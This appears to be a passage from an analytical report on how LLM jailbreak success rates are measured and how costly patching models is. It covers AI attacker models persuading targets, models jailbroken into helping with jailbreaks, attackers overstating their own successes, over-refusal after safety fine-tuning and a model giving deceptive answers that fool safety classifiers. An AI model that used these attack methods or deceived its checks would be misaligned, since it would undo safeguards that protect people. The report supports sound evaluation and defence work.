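| Qwen3 30B | Target | 50 | 71.43% |
| GPT-4o | Target | 43 | 61.43% |
| o4-mini | Target | 24 | 34.29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Target | 23 | 32.86% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Target | 2 | 2.86% |

Qwen3 235B failed mostly because it revealed its plans to the target, against its instructions. Sometimes it confused the roles and tried to prevent a jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually stopped once they had a harmful answer, while Grok 3 Mini kept prompting for more detail.

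To check whether the conversations mattered, the researchers also sent the 70 requests directly to the targets. DeepSeek-V3 did worst, giving answers with the maximum harm score of 5 to three of them. The researchers then used DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, as the attacker on ten of the requests. Only four of 900 replies scored 5, and they concluded that reasoning ability is essential. One non-reasoning model is weak evidence for that. DeepSeek-V3's average harm score as an attacker, 0.885, was also higher than the 0.55 for Qwen3 235B, which did use reasoning, though DeepSeek-V3 was tested on fewer requests.

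The attackers were less autonomous than the paper's title suggests. The researchers refined the instructions through extensive pretesting, and the attacker seemed unable to succeed when given only a brief order to jailbreak the target. The full instructions listed most of the persuasive strategies that the attackers used.

### What the 97.14% counts

Hagendorff and colleagues define their rate as the number of cases that reached the top score, divided by the number of requests. Their 97.14% is 68 of 70 requests, which matches the article's statement that the method succeeded on "all benchmark items except two". A request therefore counted as broken if any of the four attackers got a top-scoring reply from any of the nine targets. The attackers tried each request in 36 conversations, with 360 replies in total, and one top-scoring reply was enough.

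The figures for individual models are also counts of requests. In a 2025 version of the paper by Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, the margins of error for these figures match a sample size of 70. DeepSeek-R1's 90% means that it jailbroke at least one target on 63 of the 70 requests. Claude 4 Sonnet's 2.86% means that the four attackers together jailbroke it on two.

These numbers set limits on the chance that a given conversation ends in a jailbreak, but they don't measure it directly. The seven targets in the table account for at least 255 successful conversations, or 10% of the total. No pair of models can have broken more requests than either member did overall, so the maximum is about 47%. The share of replies with a top score was lower, between 2.31% and 7.89% depending on the category of request, partly because early replies are mostly small talk.

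The experiment shows that for nearly every one of these requests, at least one widely used model would answer if a reasoning model kept asking. But someone who needed an answer from Claude 4 Sonnet in particular would almost always have failed.

### How repeated tries raise a rate

Suppose that each try at a request succeeds with probability p and that the tries are independent. All K tries fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so

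P(at least one success in K tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If each try independently has a 5% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 20 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. One paper could therefore report a success rate of 5% and another 64% for the same attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 1% chance per try, which rises to about 60% over 90 tries, PAIR's limit for one request. Hagendorff and colleagues ran 36 conversations per request, so a 9.4% chance of success in each would be enough to produce a rate of 97%.

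Attempts don't all have the same chance of success. Suppose attempts succeed 10% of the time on half the requests and never on the other half. The average is 5% per attempt, but 20 attempts per request would succeed at least once on only about 44% of requests, compared with 64% if every attempt had a 5% chance. An average per attempt therefore can't be converted into a rate per request without knowing how the successes are distributed across requests.

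Some published comparisons mix the two kinds of rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, discuss a paper that reported 89% for its own method on a Llama 2 model and 31% for GCG. The paper gave its own method 392 replies per request in which to succeed but gave GCG only one. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent each of 160 requests, unchanged, to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times, with the randomness of the replies turned up. This worked at least once for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier comparison on the same model had reached 88%, although with a slightly different judge.

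Nguyen and colleagues found the same effect at an ordinary level of randomness. When they sent Llama 2 7B 50 unmodified harmful requests once each, none succeeded. When they sent each request 100 times, half succeeded at least once according to their strictest judge, and about 42% did in an informal check by hand. They also showed that the number of tries can decide which attack looks better. On Vicuna-7B, a rewriting attack beat a storytelling attack by 64% to 32%. The storytelling attack won by 66% to 16% when both were limited to five replies per request and the rewriting attack was reduced to a single line of search.

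An attacker who can retry easily and recognise a good answer cares about the share of requests that eventually succeed. A company that watches for attacks and closes accounts cares more about the share of attempts that succeed, because that share determines how many failures an attacker has to risk for each success. Either measure works for comparing a model before and after a patch if the number of tries stays the same.

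### The gap between attacker and target

The four attackers in the Hagendorff experiment differ in too many ways to show what makes a model good at attacking. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. They measured each model's general capability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. For each pair, they ran up to four attacks, including PAIR and TAP, on 50 HarmBench requests. They counted a request as broken if any of up to 25 tries worked, and they kept the result of the best attack. Both choices raise the measured success rate.

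More capable models were better attackers, with a correlation above 0.84 between exam score and average success. More capable targets were generally harder to break. For a given target, success depended on the gap between the two models, which the researchers measured with the logit function:

logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

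The logit converts a share between 0 and 1 into a number that can take any positive or negative value, so the straight line in the last equation becomes an S-shaped curve when converted back to percentages. The values 1.73 and −0.79 describe the median trend across targets.

The formula predicts that an attacker scoring 62% on the exam, about as high as any in the study, will succeed on 68% of requests against a target that scores 40%. The predicted success rate falls to 31% against an equally capable target and 9% against one that scores 80%.

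Panfilov and colleagues used the trend to predict how often human testers, whom they modelled as scoring 89.8%, will succeed. The formula gives an attack success rate of 11% against a target that scores 95%, and the rate keeps falling as targets improve. If that is right, people will find fewer jailbreaks by hand, and developers will need models to search for them.

A model already in use is predicted to become easier to jailbreak over time, because its own score stays fixed while new attackers improve. For example, a target that scores 62% has a predicted attack success rate of 31% against attackers with the same score, but 68% against an attacker that scores 80%. Developers therefore have a reason to keep testing and patching a model even when nobody has found a new jailbreak technique.

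However, three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B were far harder to break than their exam scores predicted, and the researchers left them out when calculating the trend. They attribute the difference to unusually heavy safety training. In Llama 2, this training also caused refusals of harmless requests, and in Llama 3 8B it seems to have included adversarial training. Later Llama models followed the general trend. The Hagendorff results also fit this explanation, since Llama 3.1 70B was jailbroken on 23 requests and the newer, more capable Gemini 2.5 Flash on 50. This is some of the better evidence that post-training can make a lasting difference, although nobody varied the safety training alone.

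Special training can also turn a weak model into a strong attacker. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey that has since been updated, describes attackers with only a billion parameters that jailbreak much larger models after reinforcement learning. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their curve may not capture such cases, but point out that attackers trained against one target often do badly against newer ones. The curve is probably best read as a forecast for attackers that rely on general ability.

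Within the exam, scores in social-science subjects such as psychology predicted attack success better than scores in science and engineering. The researchers suspect that successful attacks depend partly on persuasion and an understanding of people, but this is still a guess because a multiple-choice exam does not measure either directly.

### Models that refuse to attack

Safety-trained models often refuse to write attacks, and a capable model that refuses is no use as an attacker. In preliminary tests reported in *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. Users can train an open-weight model to stop refusing. Panfilov and colleagues did this for 22 models with about 1,500 examples. Owiredu-Ashley, an independent researcher, trained Llama 3.1 70B as an attacker with 10,724 examples in about ten hours on a single GPU.

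Closed models offer less protection against being used as attackers than one might expect. Kritz, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, showed that a person can jailbreak a safety-trained model into helping with jailbreaks. A team member experienced in jailbreaking persuaded one model in conversation, and the same conversation then worked on almost every other model they tried. They call the jailbroken model a J2 attacker. It plans an attack, talks to the target, reviews what went wrong and tries again, with its earlier failures still in its context. Some attackers began refusing partway through, and the team had to prepare for that.

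Scale AI, the team's company, summarises an early version of the work on its website. In that version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro jailbroke GPT-4o on 93% and 91% of HarmBench requests. In the later paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 97.5%. OpenAI's o3 had the best result against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most robust targets, at 60.5%. Some models could also jailbreak copies of themselves, and newer models did this much more readily than older ones.

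If a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests but guards less carefully against requests to help with jailbreaks, users have a way around those refusals. Once persuaded to help, the attacker model can try to get a target model to answer any number of forbidden requests.

When an attacker model refuses during a test, the target can look safer than it is. *ADVERSA* is a small study of this and other measurement problems. Its attacker pursued five harmful goals against each of three models from around the start of 2026, with one conversation of up to ten rounds per goal. Four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak, two with Claude Opus 4.6 and one each with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. With only five conversations per model, one jailbreak changes the attack success rate by 20 percentage points, so the results are too coarse to rank the three models.

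Even after its special training, the attacker refused to write an attack in three of the 41 rounds with Gemini. Those rounds still counted towards the limit, although Gemini received no attack. In earlier trials with longer conversations, the attacker also drifted from its goal: after about 15 turns it began to copy the target's friendly tone, and it eventually thanked the target for its insights. Owiredu-Ashley attributes this to the training examples, which contained only single messages.

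Three of the four jailbreaks came in the first round. In the conversations without a jailbreak, the targets refused more firmly as the rounds went on. Hagendorff and colleagues instead observed gradual escalation, but the attacker here had no training in long conversations, so this result is weak evidence about whether persistence works.

### When the judge is wrong

Every figure so far depends on a judge, and a different judge can give a very different result. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models and scored the replies in several ways. One attack translated requests into languages that are rare in training data, such as Zulu and Hmong. It scored 96.0%, the highest of the eight, when success meant that a reply contained no stock phrase of refusal. It scored 2.7%, the lowest, when a language model graded how specific and convincing the replies were.

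This was because many of the replies were useless. The researchers looked through the 50 final replies from Vicuna-7B and found that in 31 of them the model had only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

The stricter judge followed a published scheme called StrongREJECT, which gives each reply a score of

(1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c rate how specific and how convincing the reply is, from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0. A vague answer with ratings of 2 and 2 scores 0.25, and a detailed one with ratings of 4 and 4 scores 0.75. Nguyen and colleagues counted anything above 0.5 as a success.

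A convincing answer can still be wrong. Hagendorff and colleagues could check only some of the targets' replies for accuracy, and they did not run all the harmful code in them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) also cites evidence that some models give deceptive answers that sound harmful and fool safety classifiers. Most published rates therefore measure how often a model appears to comply. The rate at which it gives someone a real ability to do harm is probably lower and is much harder to measure.

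Chouldechova and colleagues set out how a judge's mistakes affect a rate based on one try per request. If a is the true success rate, then on average

measured rate = (share of real jailbreaks caught) × a + (share of failures wrongly flagged) × (1 − a)

In their example, two targets have the same true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. On the first target, the judge catches 90% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flags 30% of the failed attacks, so the measured rate is 60%. On the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. A judge that is equally accurate on two models can therefore make one of them look safer.

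Failed attacks that the judge wrongly counts as successes matter most when real successes are rare, as they should be after a good patch. Suppose an attack works 2% of the time after the patch, and the judge flags 90% of jailbreaks but also 5% of harmless replies. The measured success rate is then 6.7%, and nearly three-quarters of the counted successes are false positives.

Repeated tries compound the judge's errors. If the target refuses every time and the judge wrongly marks 5% of replies as successes at random, 64% of requests will appear to have succeeded after 20 tries each. *A Coin Flip for Safety* treats this as a way of gaming the judge, since an attack can raise its score just by producing many candidates. Attackers are also unreliable judges. When Kritz and colleagues let their J2 attackers grade their own work, the attackers marked many failed attempts as successes. The team switched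 to a separate judge during the attack and had another model, whose verdicts the attackers never saw, check the successes afterwards.

Judges can also miss real jailbreaks, and PAIR's judge missed nearly half of them. But the better judges agree fairly well with people. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six judges on two sets of replies that people had labelled. JADES did best, and StrongREJECT and the HarmBench classifier also did well. Hagendorff and colleagues scored 100 replies themselves, and their average scores closely matched those of their three judges. However, the judges agreed only moderately on the exact score, and the 97.14% figure depends on exact scores of 5.

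In *ADVERSA*, the three judges disagreed mainly about whether a refusal was hard or soft, and all of them recognised all four jailbreaks. Judges agree easily on blatant successes but are less dependable with partial answers, and with attacks or models unlike those they have seen.

### What the tests leave out

The target models in the Hagendorff experiment had only one standing instruction, to be a helpful assistant. A finished product may add safety classifiers and other outer defences, so attacks on it could succeed much less often than attacks on the model alone. When the researchers added one such defence, a fixed safety instruction attached to every message, DeepSeek-R1 got only five top-scoring replies from 900 messages.

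The choice of requests matters as much, because some standard sets include requests that are hardly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 requests used to compare 17 jailbreak methods and found questions about dating apps and how paid websites work. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's rules for only one of the set's ten requests about politics. Models had answered between 31% and 52% of the whole set without any jailbreak. Part of the success of simply asking 50 times may therefore come from requests that a model has little reason to refuse.

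Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, object to using fixed lists of requests at all. No list can cover every risk, and a developer's rules change faster than anyone can write new examples. More important for judging patches, a model that refuses the listed requests more often after being trained on them may have memorised the list without becoming safer in general.

*Jailbreak-Zero* instead starts from 14 categories of forbidden content, each with a written definition. The attacker may write any prompt that would draw out content in a category, but near-copies of earlier successes do not count. *Jailbreak-Zero* measures how many categories the attacker can succeed in, how varied its topics are and how closely its prompts resemble those of real users. These goals conflict, as success and diversity did in earlier attackers' training.

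The team's own results show how much the choice of measure matters. On HarmBench, the method succeeded on 99.5% of 200 requests against GPT-4o and 96.0% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each request, the attacker wrote 1,000 prompts, and the team tested them on small open models and sent the best 30 to the target. The request counted as a success if any of the 30 worked. In the category-based test, a prompt counted only if all five replies to it were unsafe, and an average of 21.1% of prompts worked on Llama 3.1 8B. The targets and judges differed, so the two results are not directly comparable. They are compatible, though, since 30 independent tries with a 21.1% chance each would succeed at least once 99.9% of the time.

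The team also tested how a developer might respond to these attacks. They fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model to refuse the prompts that had worked, attacked it again and repeated the process. Over two rounds, the success rate of an attacker with no special training fell by about a third, from 21.1% to 13.7% of prompts. The success rate of an attacker that the team retrained against each new version of the target fell by about a fifth, from 48.4% to 39.4%. Both attackers could write new prompts each time, so the target had not just memorised a list of prompts to refuse. A developer can also do much more than two rounds of this simple kind of fine-tuning.

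## What retraining can mean, and what each kind costs

Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model to refuse the prompts that had jailbroken it. Of the methods that people call retraining, this is one of those that need the least computing. Training a new model from scratch may take millions of times as much. The claim that large models are too expensive to retrain could therefore be right about training from scratch but badly wrong about fine-tuning.

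### Four kinds of retraining

A new pretraining run starts from random weights, so the developer also has to repeat post-training. A developer might do this to keep dangerous material out of the training text, but it is an indirect way to stop a jailbreak.

To repeat post-training, the developer starts from a saved copy of the pretrained model and does all the later training again, with the new attacks among the examples. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes several rounds of such training.

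A short fine-tune trains the finished chatbot a little further, often on a few thousand examples. The developer collects the examples before training begins and does not change them.

Adversarial training can use fresh attacks at each step instead of a fixed set of examples. Each update changes the weights, so an attack that worked before may now fail, and the attacker has to look for others. The updates can be as small as those in a short fine-tune, but the developer also has to run the search for new attacks.

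### Counting the operations

The usual estimate of the computing that training requires is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of additions and multiplications, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Tokens are the pieces into which a model divides text, and in Llama 3 an English token averages about four characters. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) explains where the 6 comes from. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter. Working out how each weight should change takes about twice as many, which adds four.

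Llama 3.1 405B is an old model by now, but Meta published the figures needed for the calculation, which companies rarely do for their strongest models. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pretrained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

This agrees with Meta's own figure. Now suppose that a developer fine-tunes the same model on 2,000 examples of about 1,000 tokens each, or 2 million tokens in total:

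6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10⁶) ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁸ operations

Pretraining takes nearly eight million times as many operations as the fine-tune. N is the same in both lines, so the ratio depends only on the amount of text. The figure of 2 million tokens is an assumption, and long conversations would need more. Even with ten times as much fine-tuning text, pretraining would take about 780,000 times as many operations.

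To turn operations into money, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

cost = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Meta trained on H100 GPUs, chips that can each do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and achieved 38% to 43% of that peak speed. At 40% of peak speed and $2 per GPU-hour, pretraining comes to about 27 million GPU-hours, or $53 million, and the fine-tune comes to 3.4 GPU-hours, or $7.

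These prices are rough. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) assumes a slower GPU at $1.50 per hour, which gives about 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ dollars per operation. At that price, pretraining would cost $129 million and the fine-tune $17.

### Memory and trial runs

Fine-tuning all the weights of Llama 3.1 405B on one H100 is impossible because the model would not fit. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone take up 810 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Training also has to store the change calculated for each weight and running averages of earlier changes. A common setup needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 6.5 terabytes, which would fill 81 GPUs before counting intermediate results. Renting 128 GPUs for an hour, most of it spent on loading and setup, would cost $256 instead of $7.

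Some newer models use only part of their weights for each token. For these models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) takes N to be the number of active parameters. Using only part of the weights lowers the number of operations but saves little memory, since the GPUs still have to hold all of them.

*Hermes 3 Technical Report* (2024) gives actual figures for post-training by a company that did not build the original models. Nous Research post-trained Meta's Llama 3.1 models, using 147 GPU-hours for the 8B model, 648 for the 70B and 2,086 for the 405B. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $300, $1,300 and $4,200. The largest model did not fit in the team's GPU memory, so they kept some parameters in ordinary computer memory, which they estimated made training 45% less efficient. Even so, the 405B run used about 1/13,000 of the GPU-hours estimated above for pretraining.

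Developers rarely get the training settings right the first time, and each attempt costs more on a larger model. By the 6ND rule, a trial on the 405B model takes about 50 times as much compute as the same trial on the 8B model. The Hermes team therefore used 8B models to choose the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. This saves a lot of money, but a large model may respond differently to the same data.

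*Olmo 3* (Allen Institute for AI, 2025) reports that training its 32B model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Pretraining took about 47 of those days and post-training about nine. The team ran each stage of post-training several times with different settings, because there is little theory to predict which settings will work, especially for reinforcement learning.

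According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), which breaks down the costs of the Olmo 3 models, development accounted for more than 91% of the computing used in post-training, so every dollar spent on a final run came with at least ten dollars of experiments. A developer patching a model with a method that already works can skip many of these experiments, but the price of a single successful run still underestimates the total cost.

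### When the training data has to be generated first

The 6ND rule works best when the text already exists. In reinforcement learning, the model first has to write its answers and receive scores for them. For GRPO, the method that compares several attempts at the same request, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts three costs. The model writes the answers, a fixed reference copy of it processes them so that the training can limit how far the model drifts, and then the training updates the weights. If D is the number of tokens in the answers,

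C ≈ 2ND + 2ND + 6ND = 10ND

This is only two-thirds more than 6ND, but the difference in money is much larger because generating text is slow. A GPU can process all the tokens of an existing text together, but a model writing new text has to finish each token before starting the next, which leaves much of the GPU's capacity unused. In their cost simulation, Denain and Wu put utilisation mostly between 15% and 35% for pretraining and between 1% and 10% for reinforcement learning.

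*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* lists 68,500 GPU-hours for generating answers and 27,400 for training on them in the reinforcement learning of Olmo 3 32B. The GPUs assigned to training spent about 75% of the time waiting for answers. For the roughly 18.7 billion tokens covered, the 6ND formula gives about 2,500 GPU-hours at 40% utilisation. The actual total was 95,900 GPU-hours, which is 38 times as many and costs about $190,000 at $2 per hour.

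Training on tasks that take many steps is expensive for the same reason. *CUA-Gym* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for models that operate a computer. One run on a model with 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, used 512 GPUs for about five days. That came to 61,440 GPU-hours, or about $120,000, mostly for the model's attempts at the tasks. Training on multi-turn jailbreaks is similar because the whole conversation has to play out before the model can learn from the result.

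Adversarial training adds the cost of running an attacker model and a judge model. Suppose that a developer wants 2,000 working attacks on Llama 3.1 405B and that each one takes 90 queries, the most that PAIR uses for one request. If every query involves 1,000 tokens and the attacker and judge are as large as the target, the search requires

3 × 2 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (2,000 × 90 × 1,000) ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁰ operations

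This is 90 times as many operations as the short fine-tune uses on the same number of examples. At 5% utilisation, it comes to about 2,500 GPU-hours, or $5,000. A hundred rounds with new attacks each time would cost about $500,000, roughly 1% of the estimated cost of pretraining.

The real cost could be higher or lower than this estimate. Using small attacker and judge models would save money, but the target should become harder to jailbreak if the training works, so later rounds may need more queries for each success. The estimate also leaves out the cost of training the attacker, which a developer building something like OpenAI's GPT-Red would have to pay.

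### Retrofitting safety for $20

Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, tested how much a short fine-tune can protect four open-weight chatbots: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B. The chatbots' developers had already given them safety training, so the experiment reasonably approximates patching a released model.

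The researchers gathered 2,949 harmful requests from nine public collections and sorted them into 27 topics. They then rewrote the requests in various jailbreak styles, which brought the total to 61,830 prompts. They put some topics and styles in the training set and others in the test set, with no overlap.

The researchers trained the chatbots with direct preference optimization (DPO). Each example consists of a prompt, an answer to prefer and an answer to avoid, and the training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. The researchers ran the training prompts on each chatbot and kept those that drew an unsafe answer, which became the answer to avoid. Two other models wrote the safe replies used as preferred answers. Each chatbot got its own set of 2,153 to 6,410 examples, so the training concentrated on mistakes that chatbot had made.

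DPO needs somewhat more computing than 6ND suggests, because it processes two answers per prompt and compares the model with an unchanged copy of itself. Still, the longest of the main training runs took only 1.59 GPU-hours for the small models and 10.23 for the large ones, which cost about $3 and $20 by the researchers' estimate. They used four GPUs for the small models and 64 for the large ones only because of memory requirements.

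Training on the full sets lowered the attack success rate by 10% to 30%, apparently in percentage points. This rate is the share of replies that a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3 8B, labelled unsafe, averaged over the attack styles. Most of the improvement came from the first 2,000 examples, except in Qwen 7B, which improved steadily as the researchers added more. Model family mattered more than size. Llama 8B was safer than Qwen 72B after only 1,000 examples, and the researchers could not explain this from what the two companies had published about their training.

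The classifier agreed with human labels about 78% of the time, slightly more often than the human raters agreed with one another. A bigger limitation is that every attack was a fixed prompt. No attacker model revised its prompts after a refusal, so the drop is not evidence of how the retrained chatbots would do against PAIR or TAP.

Fine-tuning on nearly 4,000 examples also made Llama 70B refuse more than 20% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. The other three models showed no such rise, so a developer who had tested the same amount of data on Llama 8B first would have missed the problem. Llama 8B did start refusing too much when the researchers expanded its training set to 50,000 examples. It then refused up to 35% of the prompts in the main over-refusal test and 70% in a harder version. Qwen 72B's over-refusal rate stayed stable even with 100,000 examples.

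One possible reason is that the training sets contained only harmful requests, so the models were never trained to tell them apart from harmless ones. The researchers tried mixing in ordinary examples, but this made the models less safe in every test, and they advise against it. Developers who want to avoid both problems probably need more carefully chosen data and more trials.

The $20 also excludes the work of finding the method. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues did 270 training runs and 1,048 safety evaluations. The evaluations took about 1,029 hours, compared with 45 for the training. For a fine-tune this short, testing the model can easily take longer than training it.

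### What developers spend, and who can pay

Pretraining some models is no longer expensive. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* puts the cost of pretraining EvoLM-4B, a research model with 4 billion parameters, at about $26,000. *Olmo 3* cites a figure of $5.576 million for DeepSeek V3, a much larger model.

The most expensive training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars as of July 2026, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023, according to a chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. In 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the cost of the largest final training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 per year since 2016. It projected that this cost would exceed a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend continued.

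| Kind of retraining | Example | Computing cost | Who could pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pretraining run | EvoLM-4B | About $26,000 | A university group |
| New pretraining run | Olmo 3 32B, including post-training | $2.75 million | A well-funded institute or company |
| New pretraining run | The most expensive models of 2026 | Hundreds of millions of dollars | A few large companies |
| Repeat of post-training | Hermes 3 405B | About $4,200 | A small company |
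| Repeat of post-training | Olmo 3 32B, reinforcement learning only | About $190,000 | A well-funded institute or company |
| Short fine-tune | Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, 7B to 72B | $3 to $20 | Almost anyone who has the weights |
| Adversarial training | The estimate above for Llama 3.1 405B | About $5,000 per round | A company or a well-funded research group |

Only the figure for Olmo 3's whole training includes trial runs, and none of these figures includes salaries. For the leading models it studied in 2024, Epoch AI attributed 29% to 49% of development costs to research staff.

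Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only 9.6% of it went on the final training runs of the models it released. Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. MiniMax had spent $141 million over a year, an estimated 22.6% of it on final runs, and Z.ai had spent $216 million, an estimated 12.3% of it on the same. The margins of error are wide, but all three companies spent most of the money on other things, such as experiments, synthetic data and models they never released. Repeated fine-tuning to fix weaknesses adds little to budgets like these.

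Anthropic's spending has grown particularly fast. It reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports a computing bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, of which less than a third is estimated to have gone to serving customers. In the third quarter, the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that rate, it would spend the $500,000 for a hundred rounds of adversarial training in about seven minutes. Even if a current model cost a hundred times as much to train this way, the bill would equal about half a day's spending.

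Smaller organisations have less computing power for retraining. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes how the Allen Institute repeated its post-training on Llama 3.1 405B with 256 GPUs. The team used a much smaller model for one part of the reinforcement learning to save computing power, but still didn't have enough and had to stop early. They thought longer training might have improved the model further.

A business that rents access to a closed model cannot retrain it at any price, because it does not have the weights. It has to add its own defences or wait for the developer to fix the model.

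### Where the cost claim holds

Models learn to refuse during post-training, so a developer who wants to change what a model refuses has little reason to pretrain it again from random weights. Pretraining a frontier model again for every new jailbreak would be too expensive. No company could keep paying hundreds of millions of dollars each time, and by the estimate above, pretraining Llama 3.1 405B would have taken more than two months on 16,384 GPUs.

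The computing for a short fine-tune costs very little for models with 70 billion parameters and a modest amount even for one with 405 billion. Larger models need more GPUs and more expensive trials, but the companies that build them already have the hardware.

Repeating post-training and adversarial training fall in between, and whether the claim holds for them depends on who is paying. A university or small company may be able to afford one run on a very large model but not the dozens of trials needed for a good result. The leading developers can afford both. The Associated Press's 2023 warning that fixes would take "millions of dollars" is plausible for a thorough programme with staff and testing, but companies that spend billions of dollars a year on computing can pay that many times over.

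## Why a fix covers less than the weakness it answers

A developer that can pay for retraining still has to choose what to train the model on, and how much the retraining fixes depends on that choice. A jailbreak prompt is one exact piece of text, but the method behind it, such as having the model play a villain, can produce any number of different prompts. The method works because of some weakness in the model, which other methods may also exploit.

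A filter that recognises one prompt stops only that prompt. Training on many role-play prompts can teach a model to resist role play in general, which is a much better fix. But if role play worked because the model prioritises following instructions over refusing, an attacker can switch to another kind of instruction.

This seems to have happened with Claude v1.3, which Anthropic released in April 2023 and had apparently trained to refuse harmful role play. *Jailbroken* compares it with GPT-4 on 32 harmful requests adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. The study's most effective role-play prompt worked for 75% of the requests on GPT-4 and none on Claude. Claude even refused a harmless question inside a role-play prompt, so it had probably learned to reject the format rather than the harm. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of 28 attacks worked on Claude, and the same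 was true of GPT-4.

### The two causes proposed in 2023

*Jailbroken* calls the first cause, the conflict between helping and refusing, "competing objectives." An attacker can exploit it by adding a harmless-looking instruction that the model would have to disobey in order to refuse.

To test this, the researchers changed only the part of an attack that was supposed to create the conflict. One attack worked on 22% of requests to GPT-4, but on only 6% when they replaced its key words with a neutral greeting. Another attack's success rate fell from 25% to zero when they reversed its instructions. The test used only 32 requests, so 22% is seven successes, but both rates fell, as the explanation predicts.

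The second cause, called mismatched generalization, is that safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the model can understand. When researchers wrote requests in a standard text encoding, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of them. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 3%, mostly because it could not understand the question. In this case the more capable model was easier to jailbreak, because it could read encoded requests that its safety training did not cover.

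Attacks that exploit both causes at once are harder to defend against. One combined three techniques that, used separately, had worked on 0%, 16% and 38% of requests to Claude. Even if no two had worked on the same request, together they would have covered only 54%. The combination worked on 66%, so it must have succeeded on some requests where each technique alone had failed. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* attributes such results to models overfitting the patterns in their safety training. A model patched against each technique separately may therefore still be vulnerable to the combination, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of techniques.

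Larger models and more data would not remove the first cause, according to *Jailbroken*, because it lies in what the training optimises. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose method GPT-4 built on, this was roughly

reward from human preferences − a × (distance from the original model) + b × (fit to pretraining text)

where a and b set how much the last two terms count. Those terms keep the model fluent and useful, but they also pull it back towards a model that never refused anything. The researchers suggest that developers may have to build human values into pretraining to resolve the conflict fully.

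The evidence for both causes is indirect, since the researchers could not inspect or retrain GPT-4 or Claude. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two causes a prominent hypothesis and the reasons for failure "insufficiently understood". Training methods have also changed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes models that learn to reason about the company's policies before they answer, which could help with both problems. Researchers can use newer attacks to check whether it has.

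### What an agent can do with 47 old attacks

The idea behind an attack can still have some use after the attack stops working. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RedDarwin*, collected 47 published jailbreak methods and rewrote each as a program that a coding agent could run and edit. The agent then developed new attacks by revising single methods, combining pairs, and writing new ones with no set starting point. After each trial, it read the full record of the target's answers, changed the program and tried again.

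The agent developed attacks using 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard benchmark, and four target models: Qwen3.7 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. The system kept a new attack only if it did better than the attacks it came from or resembled. Revision improved 44 of the 47 methods and raised their average success from 18.8% to 47.3% of requests. Developing a candidate took an average of about seven hours and 156 calls to the agent's language model, so reviving an old method required fairly little time and computation.

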